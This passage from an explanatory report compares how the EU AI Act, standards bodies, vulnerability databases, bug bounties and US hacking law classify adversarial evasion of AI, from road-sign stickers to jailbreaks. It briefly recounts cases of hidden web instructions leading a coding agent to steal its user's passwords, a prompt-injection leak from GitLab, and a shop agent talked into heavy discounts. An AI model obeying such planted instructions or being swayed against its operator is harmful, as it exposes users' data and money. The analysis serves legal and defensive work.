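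Treating evasion as a reliability problem suggests defending with data, training and spare sensors. Treating it as a security problem adds measures that make an attack harder to carry out. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the layers of Facebook's spam detection. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as long series of queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. A spammer has to pass every layer and doesn't get the verdict at once, which makes it hard to learn from. A company with defences like these can reasonably use a model that would do badly on RobustBench.

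A car maker has fewer such options, because it can't identify the people who put stickers on road signs or limit how many they try. But it can have the car compare the classifier's output with a map of signs and speed limits, and slow down when the two disagree. This check would catch many of the errors caused by the saboteur's stickers, the prankster's stickers, and snow.

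## How laws and standards classify evasion

The European Union's AI Act treats a saboteur's sticker as a matter of cybersecurity and an identical sticker placed by a prankster as a matter of robustness. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 15 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. Annex I covers systems in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, machinery and toys. Annex III lists sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

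Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules. But suppose the road-sign classifier reads temporary signs as a safety component of a system that manages traffic at roadworks. Annex III lists road traffic, so the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) would normally have to comply with Article 15.

### Article 15

The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes the text of the article online as *Article 15*. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's lifecycle. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, in particular those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. This covers, for example, fog on a camera lens or a broken camera.

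Paragraph 5 deals with cybersecurity and explicitly includes evasion. A system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers need technical measures against AI-specific problems, including data poisoning, attacks on confidentiality and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls "adversarial examples or model evasion".

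*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) is the most detailed legal analysis of these paragraphs among the sources considered here. Nolte, Rateike and Finck equate the legal term "robustness" with natural robustness and place adversarial robustness under the legal term "cybersecurity". They offer this mapping as a simple aid to understanding and accept that both legal terms can cover other things. On their reading, paragraph 4 concerns unintended causes, while paragraph 5 concerns deliberate acts.

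Nolte and colleagues describe the third parties in paragraph 5 as malicious, but the Act's word is "unauthorised". A researcher who tests stickers on a public road without permission is unauthorised but not malicious, while an employee who sabotages the system through a valid account may be malicious but authorised. Paragraph 4 doesn't mention intent, so a person who puts a sticker on a sign for any reason has arguably caused an inconsistency in the environment. One could therefore read paragraph 4 as covering every disturbance and paragraph 5 as adding duties for attacks.

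### From one heading to two

The Act's authors inherited an older vocabulary in which resistance to attack was part of robustness. Nolte and colleagues trace the change through three documents:

- In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines include resilience to attack in the principle of "technical robustness and safety" and don't mention cybersecurity.
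- In 2020 the Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* still listed resilience to attack under "robustness and accuracy".
- In April 2021 the Commission's first draft of the Act separated accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and moved resilience to attack to cybersecurity.

The older usage remains in Recital 27, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Under the 2019 guidelines, which the recital summarises, technical robustness includes resilience "against attempts to alter the use or performance of the AI system". Paragraph 5 of Article 15 uses nearly the same phrase for cybersecurity.

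Nolte and colleagues think Recital 27 is left over from drafting. They are probably right, since it refers to the guidelines by name. But although recitals aren't strictly binding, the Court of Justice often relies on them to interpret articles of EU law. Someone injured because of a saboteur's sticker could cite the recital to argue that the provider had also failed to meet the robustness requirement.

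Recitals 27 and 75 refer to "technical robustness", but Article 15 refers only to "robustness". The terms may be synonyms, or "robustness" may be the wider term, since paragraph 4 of the article calls for organisational measures as well as technical ones. An organisational measure at the roadworks might be a rule that someone inspects the camera every morning.

### The conflict with the Cybersecurity Act

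The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cybersecurity as the activities needed to protect network and information systems, their users and other people from cyber threats. A cyber threat is any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt such systems or otherwise harm those people. This definition doesn't require an attacker, so a power cut at a data centre counts as a cyber threat. On a literal reading, fog that makes the sign classifier err might count too.

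Nolte and colleagues therefore object that the AI Act artificially splits an existing concept by leaving deliberate threats under cybersecurity and moving accidental ones to robustness. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act counts as evidence that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This suggests that the Cybersecurity Act's older, wider definition applies in the AI Act too, which would contradict the split.

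The conflict may be smaller in practice than in concept. According to a footnote in the same paper, a certificate counts only to the extent that it covers what Article 15 requires. If the sign system's certificate covers power cuts but not stickers, it is not evidence that the system can withstand stickers. The maker also can't use the part about power cuts to satisfy paragraph 4, because Article 42(2) creates a presumption for cybersecurity only. The maker could then face two assessments of the same backup battery, which would be wasteful but not contradictory.

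A second law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which include most software and connected devices. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 77*, a high-risk system that meets those requirements should also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity demonstrates this. This does not extend to the AI Act's requirements for robustness and accuracy. Under the recital, the risk assessment should also consider AI-specific vulnerabilities "such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks". Classifying evasion as cybersecurity therefore affects which documents a provider can use to show compliance. A provider can include a test against adversarial stickers in its product-security file but needs separate evidence of how the system performs in fog.

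### "As resilient as possible"

The two paragraphs also differ in how much they demand. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but only "resilient" to attacks, and the technical solutions for cybersecurity need only be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the robustness requirement is stricter. They suggest this is because providers can mainly control accidental causes but cannot control attackers.

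This reason applies to software faults but not to the weather, because a provider can control neither fog nor an attacker. A better justification for the difference would be that fog doesn't adapt as an attacker does, so providers can predict its effects more easily.

The wording also permits the opposite reading. "Resilient", without qualification, might require providers to achieve resilience, while "as resilient as possible" requires only what is possible. Other parts of the Act make an extreme version of either reading unlikely. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9 allows some remaining risk if it is tolerable. A court would probably not require perfect resistance to stickers or unlimited spending on performance in fog.

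Adversarial training can make a model less accurate in fog, so if the maker of the sign system uses it against stickers, the system may comply better with paragraph 5 and worse with paragraph 4. Article 9(4) calls for an "appropriate balance" between measures of this kind but doesn't explain how to achieve it. If paragraph 4 is stricter, the maker should give priority to fog, even if it considers sabotage the greater danger.

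### Is a sticker an AI-specific vulnerability?

Paragraph 5 distinguishes system vulnerabilities in general from AI-specific ones but defines neither. Nolte and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which a non-AI model, such as a program that follows rules written by human experts, replaces the AI model. If the vulnerability disappears, it was AI-specific.

The test's result depends on the sticker. Suppose the replacement program outputs "stop" whenever it detects a red octagon and reads speed limits by comparing each digit with a stored template.

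| Sticker | Learned classifier | Hand-written program | AI-specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small black and white patches on a stop sign | "Speed limit 50" | "Stop" | Yes |
| A strip that turns a 30 into an 80 | "Speed limit 80" | "Speed limit 80" | No |
| A patch that hides two corners of a stop sign | "Give way" | No sign found | Unclear |

The first case matches the usual idea of an adversarial example. In the second, most people would misread the sign too, so the weakness is relying on signs that anyone can alter. In the third, both programs fail, but for different reasons and with different results. The learned classifier may have given too much weight to a pattern in the patch, and the hand-written program can't recognise an octagon with six visible corners.

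The answer also depends on who writes the replacement. A program that looked for the letters S, T, O and P instead of the octagon might withstand the patch in the third row, but an attacker who knew about the replacement would look for a sticker that fooled it. The replacement may remove the vulnerability if that term means only that this particular sticker works, but the vulnerability may well remain if it means that some harmless-looking sticker works.

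Older forms of evasion often fail the proposed test for AI-specific vulnerabilities. A spammer who misspells a telltale word gets past a trained filter, but would also get past a hand-written list of banned words, so this weakness isn't AI-specific under the test. Article 15, however, lists model evasion among the AI-specific vulnerabilities without any such condition. The difference has little legal effect. Nolte and colleagues treat AI-specific vulnerabilities as a subset of system vulnerabilities, and the general duty in paragraph 5 covers the whole set. The test is more useful to an engineer deciding whether to retrain the model or change the rest of the system.

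The list in paragraph 5 ends with "model flaws", a term with no established meaning in machine learning. In ordinary software a flaw is usually a programming mistake, but most evasion exploits a model that works as its developers built it. Nolte and colleagues would interpret the term as any flaw that enables someone to exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. On that interpretation, the provider's duty covers the weakness even before anyone attacks, and the division by intent becomes less sharp because a saboteur could exploit the same flaw that the prankster triggers by accident.

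### Agents and the two meanings of robustness

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how the Act would apply to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal with limited supervision. The paper uses "robustness" in both senses. In the chapter on misuse, it means that a system keeps working as intended when users or third parties deliberately try to subvert its safeguards, which a footnote identifies as adversarial robustness. In the chapter on performance, it means stable behaviour under changing conditions.

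The difference from Article 15 is therefore mainly in the labels, since they quote paragraph 5 as the source of the duty to resist manipulation. But their definition includes users, whereas paragraph 5 refers only to unauthorised third parties. This matters a good deal for agents. Anthropic had its AI model Claude run a small office shop, and employees talked it into steep discounts. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, the shop lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The customers only talked to the agent, which they were allowed to do.

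Gardhouse and colleagues discuss the shop under performance, as a case of uneven ability. Under misuse, they discuss an incident in which hidden instructions on a website led Google's coding agent Antigravity to steal its user's passwords and code. The Antigravity case fits paragraph 5 well, because the website's author had no right to direct the agent. The shop could go under either paragraph. A shop of this kind wouldn't be high-risk, but an agent that allocates housing assistance might be, and applicants would have much stronger reasons to persuade it.

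They consider robustness the most suitable of the Act's performance requirements for agents because it only requires stable behaviour. Accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with, and there may be none when an agent has to weigh efficiency against fairness in allocating housing. They object, however, that Article 15 gives too narrow a picture of how to achieve robustness. Backup systems and shutdown mechanisms help when a component breaks, but they help less when every component works and the agent pursues its goal in a way that nobody wanted.

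The list of attacks in paragraph 5 is similarly limited, because it concerns tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points. An attacker can also lead an agent through a series of steps that each look harmless, so no single input is clearly the adversarial example. The general duty at the start of the paragraph is broad enough to cover such an attack, but a provider who only works through the list could miss it.

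### Other standards and guidance

Outside the AI Act, how a document classifies evasion often depends on what kind of body wrote it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework treats robustness as part of being "valid and reliable", and lists adversarial examples as a common security concern under "secure and resilient". This is close to the division in Article 15. But the framework also relates resilience to robustness and extends resilience to adversarial use of a model, so the two headings aren't fully separate.

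NIST's taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, is entirely about security. Its 2025 edition has separate schemes for predictive systems, such as classifiers, and generative ones, such as chatbots. The three main classes of attack on predictive systems are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. For generative systems, the main classes are supply-chain attacks, direct prompting attacks (which include jailbreaks) and indirect prompt injection. The taxonomy also adds an attacker goal, misuse enablement, which means getting a system to do what its owner has tried to prevent. Having separate schemes is sensible because definitions of evasion made for classifiers don't fit jailbreaks.

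The ISO/IEC 24029 series places the same weakness under robustness. One measure in its draft Part 3 is the smallest alteration that changes an output, which an assessor can calculate without assuming that anyone wants to make it. ISO/IEC 27090, by contrast, belongs to a family of information security standards and gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, so a sticker can count there as a threat rather than a disturbance.

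ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications, sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems in its standard EN 304 223. The AI Exchange is a public guide to AI threats and defences from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. It lists evasion as a threat that arises through use of the model, and lists prompt injection separately.

| Document | Heading for evasion or for the weakness behind it |
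|---|---|
| *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, 2019 | Technical robustness and safety |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Cybersecurity |
| AI Act, Recital 27 | Technical robustness |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Secure and resilient |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Security, as an attack on integrity |
| Poretschkin and colleagues | Reliability |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Robustness |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Information security |
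| ETSI EN 304 223 | Cybersecurity |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Security |

Most of these laws and standards classify evasion as a security problem, but that is weak evidence about what evasion is. A committee writing a security standard will describe an attack as a security problem, while a committee on the quality of neural networks will describe the same errors as a lack of robustness. Neither committee has to reject the other's description. Article 15 is different because a provider's legal duties depend on the heading under which evasion is placed.

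### Standards, guidelines and dates

Article 15 contains no numbers. The EU usually leaves such details to harmonised standards, which industry and other interested parties draw up through the standards bodies and the Commission then approves. Following them is voluntary, but if a provider does so, its system is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for the AI Act by 30 April 2025, including specifications for both robustness and cybersecurity.

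The standards were late. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the reasons for the regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, and Recital 2 names their delayed preparation as one cause of heavier burdens than expected. The law firm CMS also mentions delayed guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 15:

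- For uses listed in Annex III, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains.
- For systems in products covered by Annex I, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

As of October 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The maker of the roadworks system has until December 2027. The Act may also impose fewer requirements on some Annex I products. The Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's duties because another product law already gives equivalent protection, so some of a medical device maker's robustness duties might eventually come from device law instead.

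The Commission is also responsible for guidelines on applying Article 15. The draft guidelines it published in May 2026 cover an earlier step, deciding which systems are high-risk. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a provider of a general-purpose system can't avoid the high-risk category merely by adding a disclaimer to its terms of service if high-risk uses remain feasible and foreseeable. Such guidance determines who must test for evasion but doesn't set how well a system must perform on those tests.

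Under paragraph 2 of Article 15, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but the paragraph doesn't mention cybersecurity. If "robustness" there has the narrow meaning of paragraph 4, a benchmark of accuracy under attack, such as RobustBench, would be covered only if it counted as one of the other metrics. It might, but the people who write the standards will have to decide.

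### What a provider has to do

The table summarises the different duties for the maker of the roadworks system.

| | Robustness | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Source of trouble | Errors, faults and inconsistencies | Attempts by unauthorised third parties |
| Required level | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient", with appropriate technical solutions |
| Measures | Technical and organisational | Technical |
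| Examples in Article 15 | Backups, fail-safe plans, control of feedback loops | Prevention, detection, response and control of attacks |
| Help from other laws | None comparable | Cybersecurity Act certificates; Cyber Resilience Act declarations |

For robustness, the maker would list the conditions at roadworks, such as fog, dust, glare and dirty signs, and measure the system's errors in each. It might add a second camera and have the system display the lowest speed limit whenever the cameras disagree. For cybersecurity, it would describe likely attackers, have a team try to fool the system with stickers, and assign someone to detect attacks and respond as they happen. It must tell the deployer, here the road authority, what level of robustness and cybersecurity to expect and which known conditions could reduce it.

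Both duties apply to the whole system, not only the model. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers should assess each component separately and then combine the results. Suppose the classifier misreads 850 of 1,000 signs under attack, and the system checks every reading against the authority's plan of installed signs. If this check catches 90% of the errors, the system acts on 85 wrong readings. The classifier's accuracy under attack is 15%, but only 8.5% of the attacks affect traffic. An assessor who tested only the classifier would badly underestimate the system's robustness. Testing only the whole system might not reveal how much it depends on an up-to-date plan.

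Paragraph 1 also requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle, another term the Act does not define. For natural disturbances, a provider could measure consistency by recording accuracy every month and checking how much it varies. Under attack, accuracy can fall without any change to the system or its operating conditions, because someone has devised a better attack. A provider that reports the same result against the same old attack each year would look consistent but might be increasingly exposed to newer ones. To comply in substance, it would have to update the attacks it tests against as well as its defences.

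The cybersecurity column omits organisational measures. Other EU laws on security, including the General Data Protection Regulation, require them alongside technical ones, and Nolte and colleagues consider it unclear whether providers of high-risk AI must take them as well. At the roadworks, the best defence against stickers may be a worker who checks the signs each morning. Article 26 partly addresses the omission by requiring deployers to take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. The provider could include the daily check in the instructions, and the road authority would then have to carry it out.

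### What could fall between the headings

The clearest gap concerns authorised users. A site worker with a valid login might enter misleading data to raise the displayed speed limit and shorten a traffic jam. It isn't clear that the worker is an unauthorised third party or that the result is an error or fault. A court could extend either paragraph to cover the case, by calling the worker unauthorised for this purpose or by treating the misleading entry as an inconsistency that arises from interaction with a person. Until a court does so, a provider can't be sure which standard applies, and the safest course is to test for such behaviour under both.

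A provider might also fail to test for stickers because two departments each leave them to the other. The engineers responsible for robustness could treat altered inputs as a security matter, while the security staff could concentrate on passwords and networks and leave image errors to the engineers. Article 15 does not permit this, since its two paragraphs together cover both the prankster and the saboteur. But the provider's documents could look complete under each heading without including any test with a sticker. A shared list of disturbances showing who tests each one would prevent this.

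For general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, the Act lacks a requirement for natural robustness. Its rules for these models have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable ones) to test them against adversaries and to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Nolte and colleagues found no corresponding duty to withstand noisy data or distribution shift. They suspect the omission results from the negotiations, because the first draft of the Act didn't cover general-purpose models. Providers of other general-purpose models have neither duty.

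The rules for these models also depart from the division by intent. Recital 115 includes "accidental model leakage" among the matters that cybersecurity protection should address. Attackers can use a leaked model to prepare evasion in private. The Act thus classifies an accident as a security matter because of what it makes possible. The same reasoning would put a model's weakness to stickers under cybersecurity even if nobody ever exploited it deliberately.

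If a general-purpose model is part of a high-risk system, Article 15 applies to the whole system. For example, the maker of the roadworks system might buy a general-purpose image model and build its sign reader on it. The supplier need not have tested the model in fog, but the maker must ensure that the finished system works in fog, perhaps without being able to retrain the model or inspect its training data.

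## How vulnerability databases, bug bounties and computer-crime law treat evasion

Suppose a researcher finds that a small patterned sticker makes the roadworks system read a stop sign as "speed limit 50", and reports this to the maker. If the maker treats the report as a security vulnerability, it may publish an identifier for the flaw, pay the researcher and tell road authorities to act. If it treats the misreading as an ordinary error, it may just add photographs to the next training set. If somebody puts the sticker on a real sign, a prosecutor has to decide whether they attacked a computer or only defaced a sign.

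### How security staff record flaws

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, such as the buffer overflow, in which a program copies data into a space too small for it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) gives identifiers to specific flaws in specific products. For example, an overflow in version 3.2 of a media player might get a CVE identifier and a record listing buffer overflow as the weakness, and version 3.3 would contain the fix. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs both lists and lets software companies and others assign CVE identifiers.

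*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains why a CVE identifier matters. Scanning tools look up which CVEs affect the software on a computer and tell its owner what to update. When US government rules require agencies to patch "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with a CVE. A fix removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, while a mitigation, such as filtering inputs, only makes the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful.

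The type of mistake the sticker exploits is easy to name, but it's unclear whether the vulnerability is this sticker, this version of the model or the way the maker trained it. There may also be no fix, since an attacker might get around retraining with another sticker.

### CWE-1039

MITRE has had an entry for this type of weakness, *CWE-1039*, since March 2018. The entry covers products that use machine learning or a similar mechanism to recognise complex inputs, but don't properly detect or handle inputs that someone has modified or constructed in a way that causes the product to recognise the wrong thing. One of its examples is a road sign altered to mislead a self-driving car. The short definition doesn't mention intent, so it covers a sticker put on the sign as a prank as well as one meant as sabotage. It doesn't cover errors caused by fog, because nobody has modified the sign.

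The rest of the entry mixes security with reliability. It classifies the weakness under "Protection Mechanism Failure" and describes attackers who trigger wrong security decisions. But the causes it lists are too little training data and inadequate testing, and its remedies include adversarial training and handing doubtful cases to a person. It still recommends defensive distillation, a training method that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016.

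MITRE allows people to cite the entry in a CVE record only after a careful review of the original mistake, because the entry is very general and the list has nothing more specific beneath it. Few records cite it. The tracker cve.yack.one's *CWE-1039* page counts three. The records under this heading include:

- a flaw in Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric sign-in, that let someone at the computer pass as its user, as described in OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644*;
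- a flaw in Cisco's network filter Snort that let outsiders bypass its policies, listed on GCVE's *CWE-1039* page;
- a flaw in a program called Aidex that let a logged-in user list other people's credentials.

In each case someone got past a security control. A phone that files a picture of a dog under "cats" has the same weakness as Windows Hello, but the error would probably not receive a CVE.

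CWE-1039 also gives chatbot jailbreaks as an example and calls them "prompt injection attacks", although many researchers reserve that name for a third party's hidden instructions. The list has a separate entry, CWE-1427, for programs that build prompts from outside text. CIRCL's *CWE-1427* page explains that language models often can't distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones. Such flaws can fit the CVE system well. In one case on GCVE's *CWE-1427* page, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion in GitLab, a platform for software developers. The record lists the product, the breach of confidentiality and the affected versions, so customers know what to update.

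### Can a property of nearly all models be one vulnerability?

In 2020 the CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in note VU#425163 that attackers can cause arbitrary errors in classifiers trained by gradient descent. The note had no CVE identifier, and Spring and colleagues, several of whom had worked on it, asked whether it should have one under the rules of the time.

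The rules didn't define a vulnerability strictly. They accepted anything a product's owner called a vulnerability, but gradient descent has no owner to make that decision. The rules also advised treating a flaw as a vulnerability if it violated the product's security policy, and Spring and colleagues suggest that a maximum error rate could count as such a policy. Suppose the maker of the sign reader promises to misread at most 5% of signs. The attack that causes errors on 85% violates that policy, but so does fog, which causes errors on 10%. The policy would therefore have to be limited to errors an attacker can cause.

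The next step was to decide how many CVE identifiers to assign. If developers can use a shared method safely, each product that uses it unsafely gets its own identifier. For example, computer arithmetic with decimals has known pitfalls that programmers can avoid, so the CVE goes to the careless program rather than the arithmetic. If there is no safe way to use the method, the method itself gets a single identifier. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so Spring and colleagues concluded that VU#425163 should get a single CVE under a literal reading of the rules, shared by all the affected products.

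Several analysts at the centre disagreed, preferring to call the problem a weakness and leave it to the CWE list. They argued that some models never receive input from an attacker, and that many organisations require their staff to fix every CVE promptly, which nobody could have done here. The paper doesn't resolve the disagreement.

It also considers giving identifiers to individual trained models. Its example is a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from two widely used person detectors. A warning about them could include practical advice, such as using infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a print. But every released model would then have at least one open CVE. Spring and colleagues expected no more than several hundred of these CVEs a year, an estimate that is probably too low now that developers publish so many more models.

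A severity score is just as hard to assign. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates flaws from 0 to 10 by their reasonable worst case. Spring and colleagues reasoned that, in some product, an attacker could exploit VU#425163 over a network, easily, without an account or a user's help, and that the error could spread beyond the model and crash a car. Those answers give the maximum score of 10.0, even if no secrets leak. An attacker who puts a sticker on a sign has to be there in person, and changing only the "network" answer to "physical" lowers the score to 7.3. A training method can be used in any number of products, so its worst case is of little help in judging a particular one.

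NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should almost never get identifiers. It proposes two questions:

1. Did the model fail at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and repair it?

NVIDIA answers no to both questions for adversarial examples. It argues that the model "applies its parameters as trained" and that the fault lies with an application that doesn't detect or limit hostile queries. NVIDIA compares this to a website that passes a visitor's text to its database unchecked. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the website. NVIDIA makes a possible exception for models with a deliberately planted backdoor, because people can identify and replace the poisoned file.

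The answer to the first question would also rule out buffer overflows, since a program with one still runs its code as written. And nobody designed the sign reader to read a stop sign as a speed limit. The second question is better, since nobody can act on an identifier that applies to every model. But it allows exceptions other than backdoors. Spring and colleagues mention CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple could name the product and ship a better model, which is all that the CVE system needs. It therefore makes sense to record the general susceptibility once, as a weakness, and to give CVEs to products in which a known trick defeats a protection and the owner can do something about it.

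According to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the CVE Program's AI working group presented a draft playbook in October 2025 on when flaws in AI products should get CVE identifiers. The draft concentrated on prompt injection and on bugs in the code that loads model files, and the group stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models. The board discussed the need for clearer guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits.

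Someone also has to show that a reported flaw is real. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes the reporting of harm from AI as ad hoc, compared with the established procedures for software. A crash on one file usually proves a software bug, but one misread photograph proves little about a classifier whose makers already know that it misreads 3% of signs. A researcher who reports a sticker that fools the classifier would have to show that it works on many signs and from many angles.

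### How companies sort the reports they receive

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The rules for which reports qualify amount to a working definition of a security flaw.

Google extended its bounties to generative AI in October 2023. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, it received more than 140 reports in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to change something, a rate similar to that for its other products. Jailbreaks didn't qualify, partly because they usually affect only the user's own session and any model may have infinitely many of them. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays whoever reports a bug first.

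Google says that jailbreaks have real negative effects, and none of these reasons implies otherwise. The first reason is incomplete, because a person who gets dangerous instructions in a private session can use them to hurt someone else. The other two are about how hard it is to run a bounty, and they would also apply to stickers, since nobody can count the stickers that make a sign reader misread a sign.

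Google had trouble even reproducing some reports, because a chatbot may give the bad answer only about once in a hundred attempts. To have a 95% chance of seeing such an answer at least once, a tester needs n attempts, where

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

which gives n ≈ 300. A tester who gives up after 20 attempts will miss the problem about 82% of the time.

In October 2025 Google opened a separate bounty for AI products. *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the program still excludes jailbreaks, content-related prompt injections and alignment issues. It covers attacks that steal data or model parameters, or that persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment. According to SecurityWeek, the top basic reward is $20,000, for attacks on flagship products that change a victim's account or data. Hidden instructions can therefore count as a security bug if they make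 an assistant act against its user, but not if they only make it write something offensive.

OpenAI (2025) draws a similar line in its policy on assigning CVE identifiers for its own products. The policy covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. It excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", including jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, which it directs to other channels without explaining the division. OpenAI also generally assigns identifiers only to flaws in software it distributes, not to those on its own servers. If hidden instructions made an online assistant leak a user's files, the leak would be within the policy's scope but would probably still get no CVE, because customers would have nothing to install.

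Microsoft (2023) added three groups of AI flaws to the scheme it uses to rate vulnerability reports. One of them, "inference manipulation", fits evasion closely. It covers flaws that let someone manipulate a model's response to individual requests without modifying the model. Stickers that fool a sign reader, jailbreaks and hidden instructions all fit this definition. Microsoft treats them all as possible vulnerabilities and uses the severity rating to separate nuisances from serious breaches.

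Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks through a separate programme. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden questions at once, against safeguards it hadn't yet released. Limiting the offer to universal jailbreaks partly answers Google's objections, because they are rarer and easier to tell apart. A car maker could similarly pay only for stickers that work on most signs of a given type.

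A report that a sticker fools the roadworks system could therefore count as a vulnerability under Microsoft's scheme, but its status is less clear elsewhere. Under Google's and OpenAI's rules, which were written mainly for chatbots and assistants, it depends on what the wrong answer leads to. There is little to report if the wrong speed limit only appears on a laboratory screen, but if an attacker can use it to redirect traffic, it threatens the system's integrity.

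### Is deceiving a model a computer crime?

Ryan Calo and colleagues posed the legal question in the title of a 2018 paper, *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* Congress passed the main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in 1986 with people who break into computers in mind, but someone who shows a camera a misleading sign doesn't break into anything.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) identifies two relevant parts of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One forbids obtaining information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The other forbids knowingly transmitting a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation. The Act defines damage broadly, as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

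The Supreme Court narrowed the first part in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use for work. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because the Act covers people who obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse access they have. The Court left open whether only technical barriers can put something off limits, or whether a contract or policy can too.

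Different kinds of evasion come out differently under these rules:

- **A false face at a login.** Someone who fools a face-recognition login and reads the owner's files has obtained information without authorisation. The trick replaces a stolen password, and the law has no difficulty with it.
- **A chatbot that breaks its rules.** A customer who talks a shop's chatbot into swearing has used permitted access for a purpose the shop dislikes, much as the sergeant did. If the chatbot reveals another customer's address, the case against the customer is stronger, because that record was arguably off limits. A prosecutor who relied only on the terms of use would run into the question that the Court left open.
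- **Hidden instructions.** The author of a malicious web page never logs in to anything. The assistant fetches the files, using its owner's permissions. A court could regard the assistant as the author's tool and find unauthorised access, or could look to the damage provision if the instructions delete or alter data.
- **A sticker on a sign.** The saboteur obtains no information, so only the damage provision could apply. A court would have to accept that a printed pattern seen by a camera is a transmission, and that a system which misreads one sign but is otherwise unchanged has suffered damage.

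The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's definition of damage covers the sticker if a wrong output impairs the integrity of a system. But the Supreme Court remarked in *Van Buren* that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms such as corrupted files. This favours whoever placed the sticker, but it doesn't settle the question because the case didn't involve a damage charge. A criminal case could therefore depend on the old dispute over whether evasion compromises a model's integrity.

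Musser and colleagues recommended leaving the Act alone for now. Many malicious attacks on AI are probably illegal under other laws. For example, the saboteur has tampered with a road sign and endangered drivers, and prosecutors treated the man who wore wigs to get past face recognition as a fraudster. An offence of "AI hacking" could easily be too broad, and might cover a person who wears sunglasses to avoid a camera or a researcher who tests a model for weaknesses. The Act already gave researchers reason to worry, though companies can reduce the risk by publishing rules that authorise testing. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice also told its prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith. That policy doesn't change the law or prevent a company from suing.

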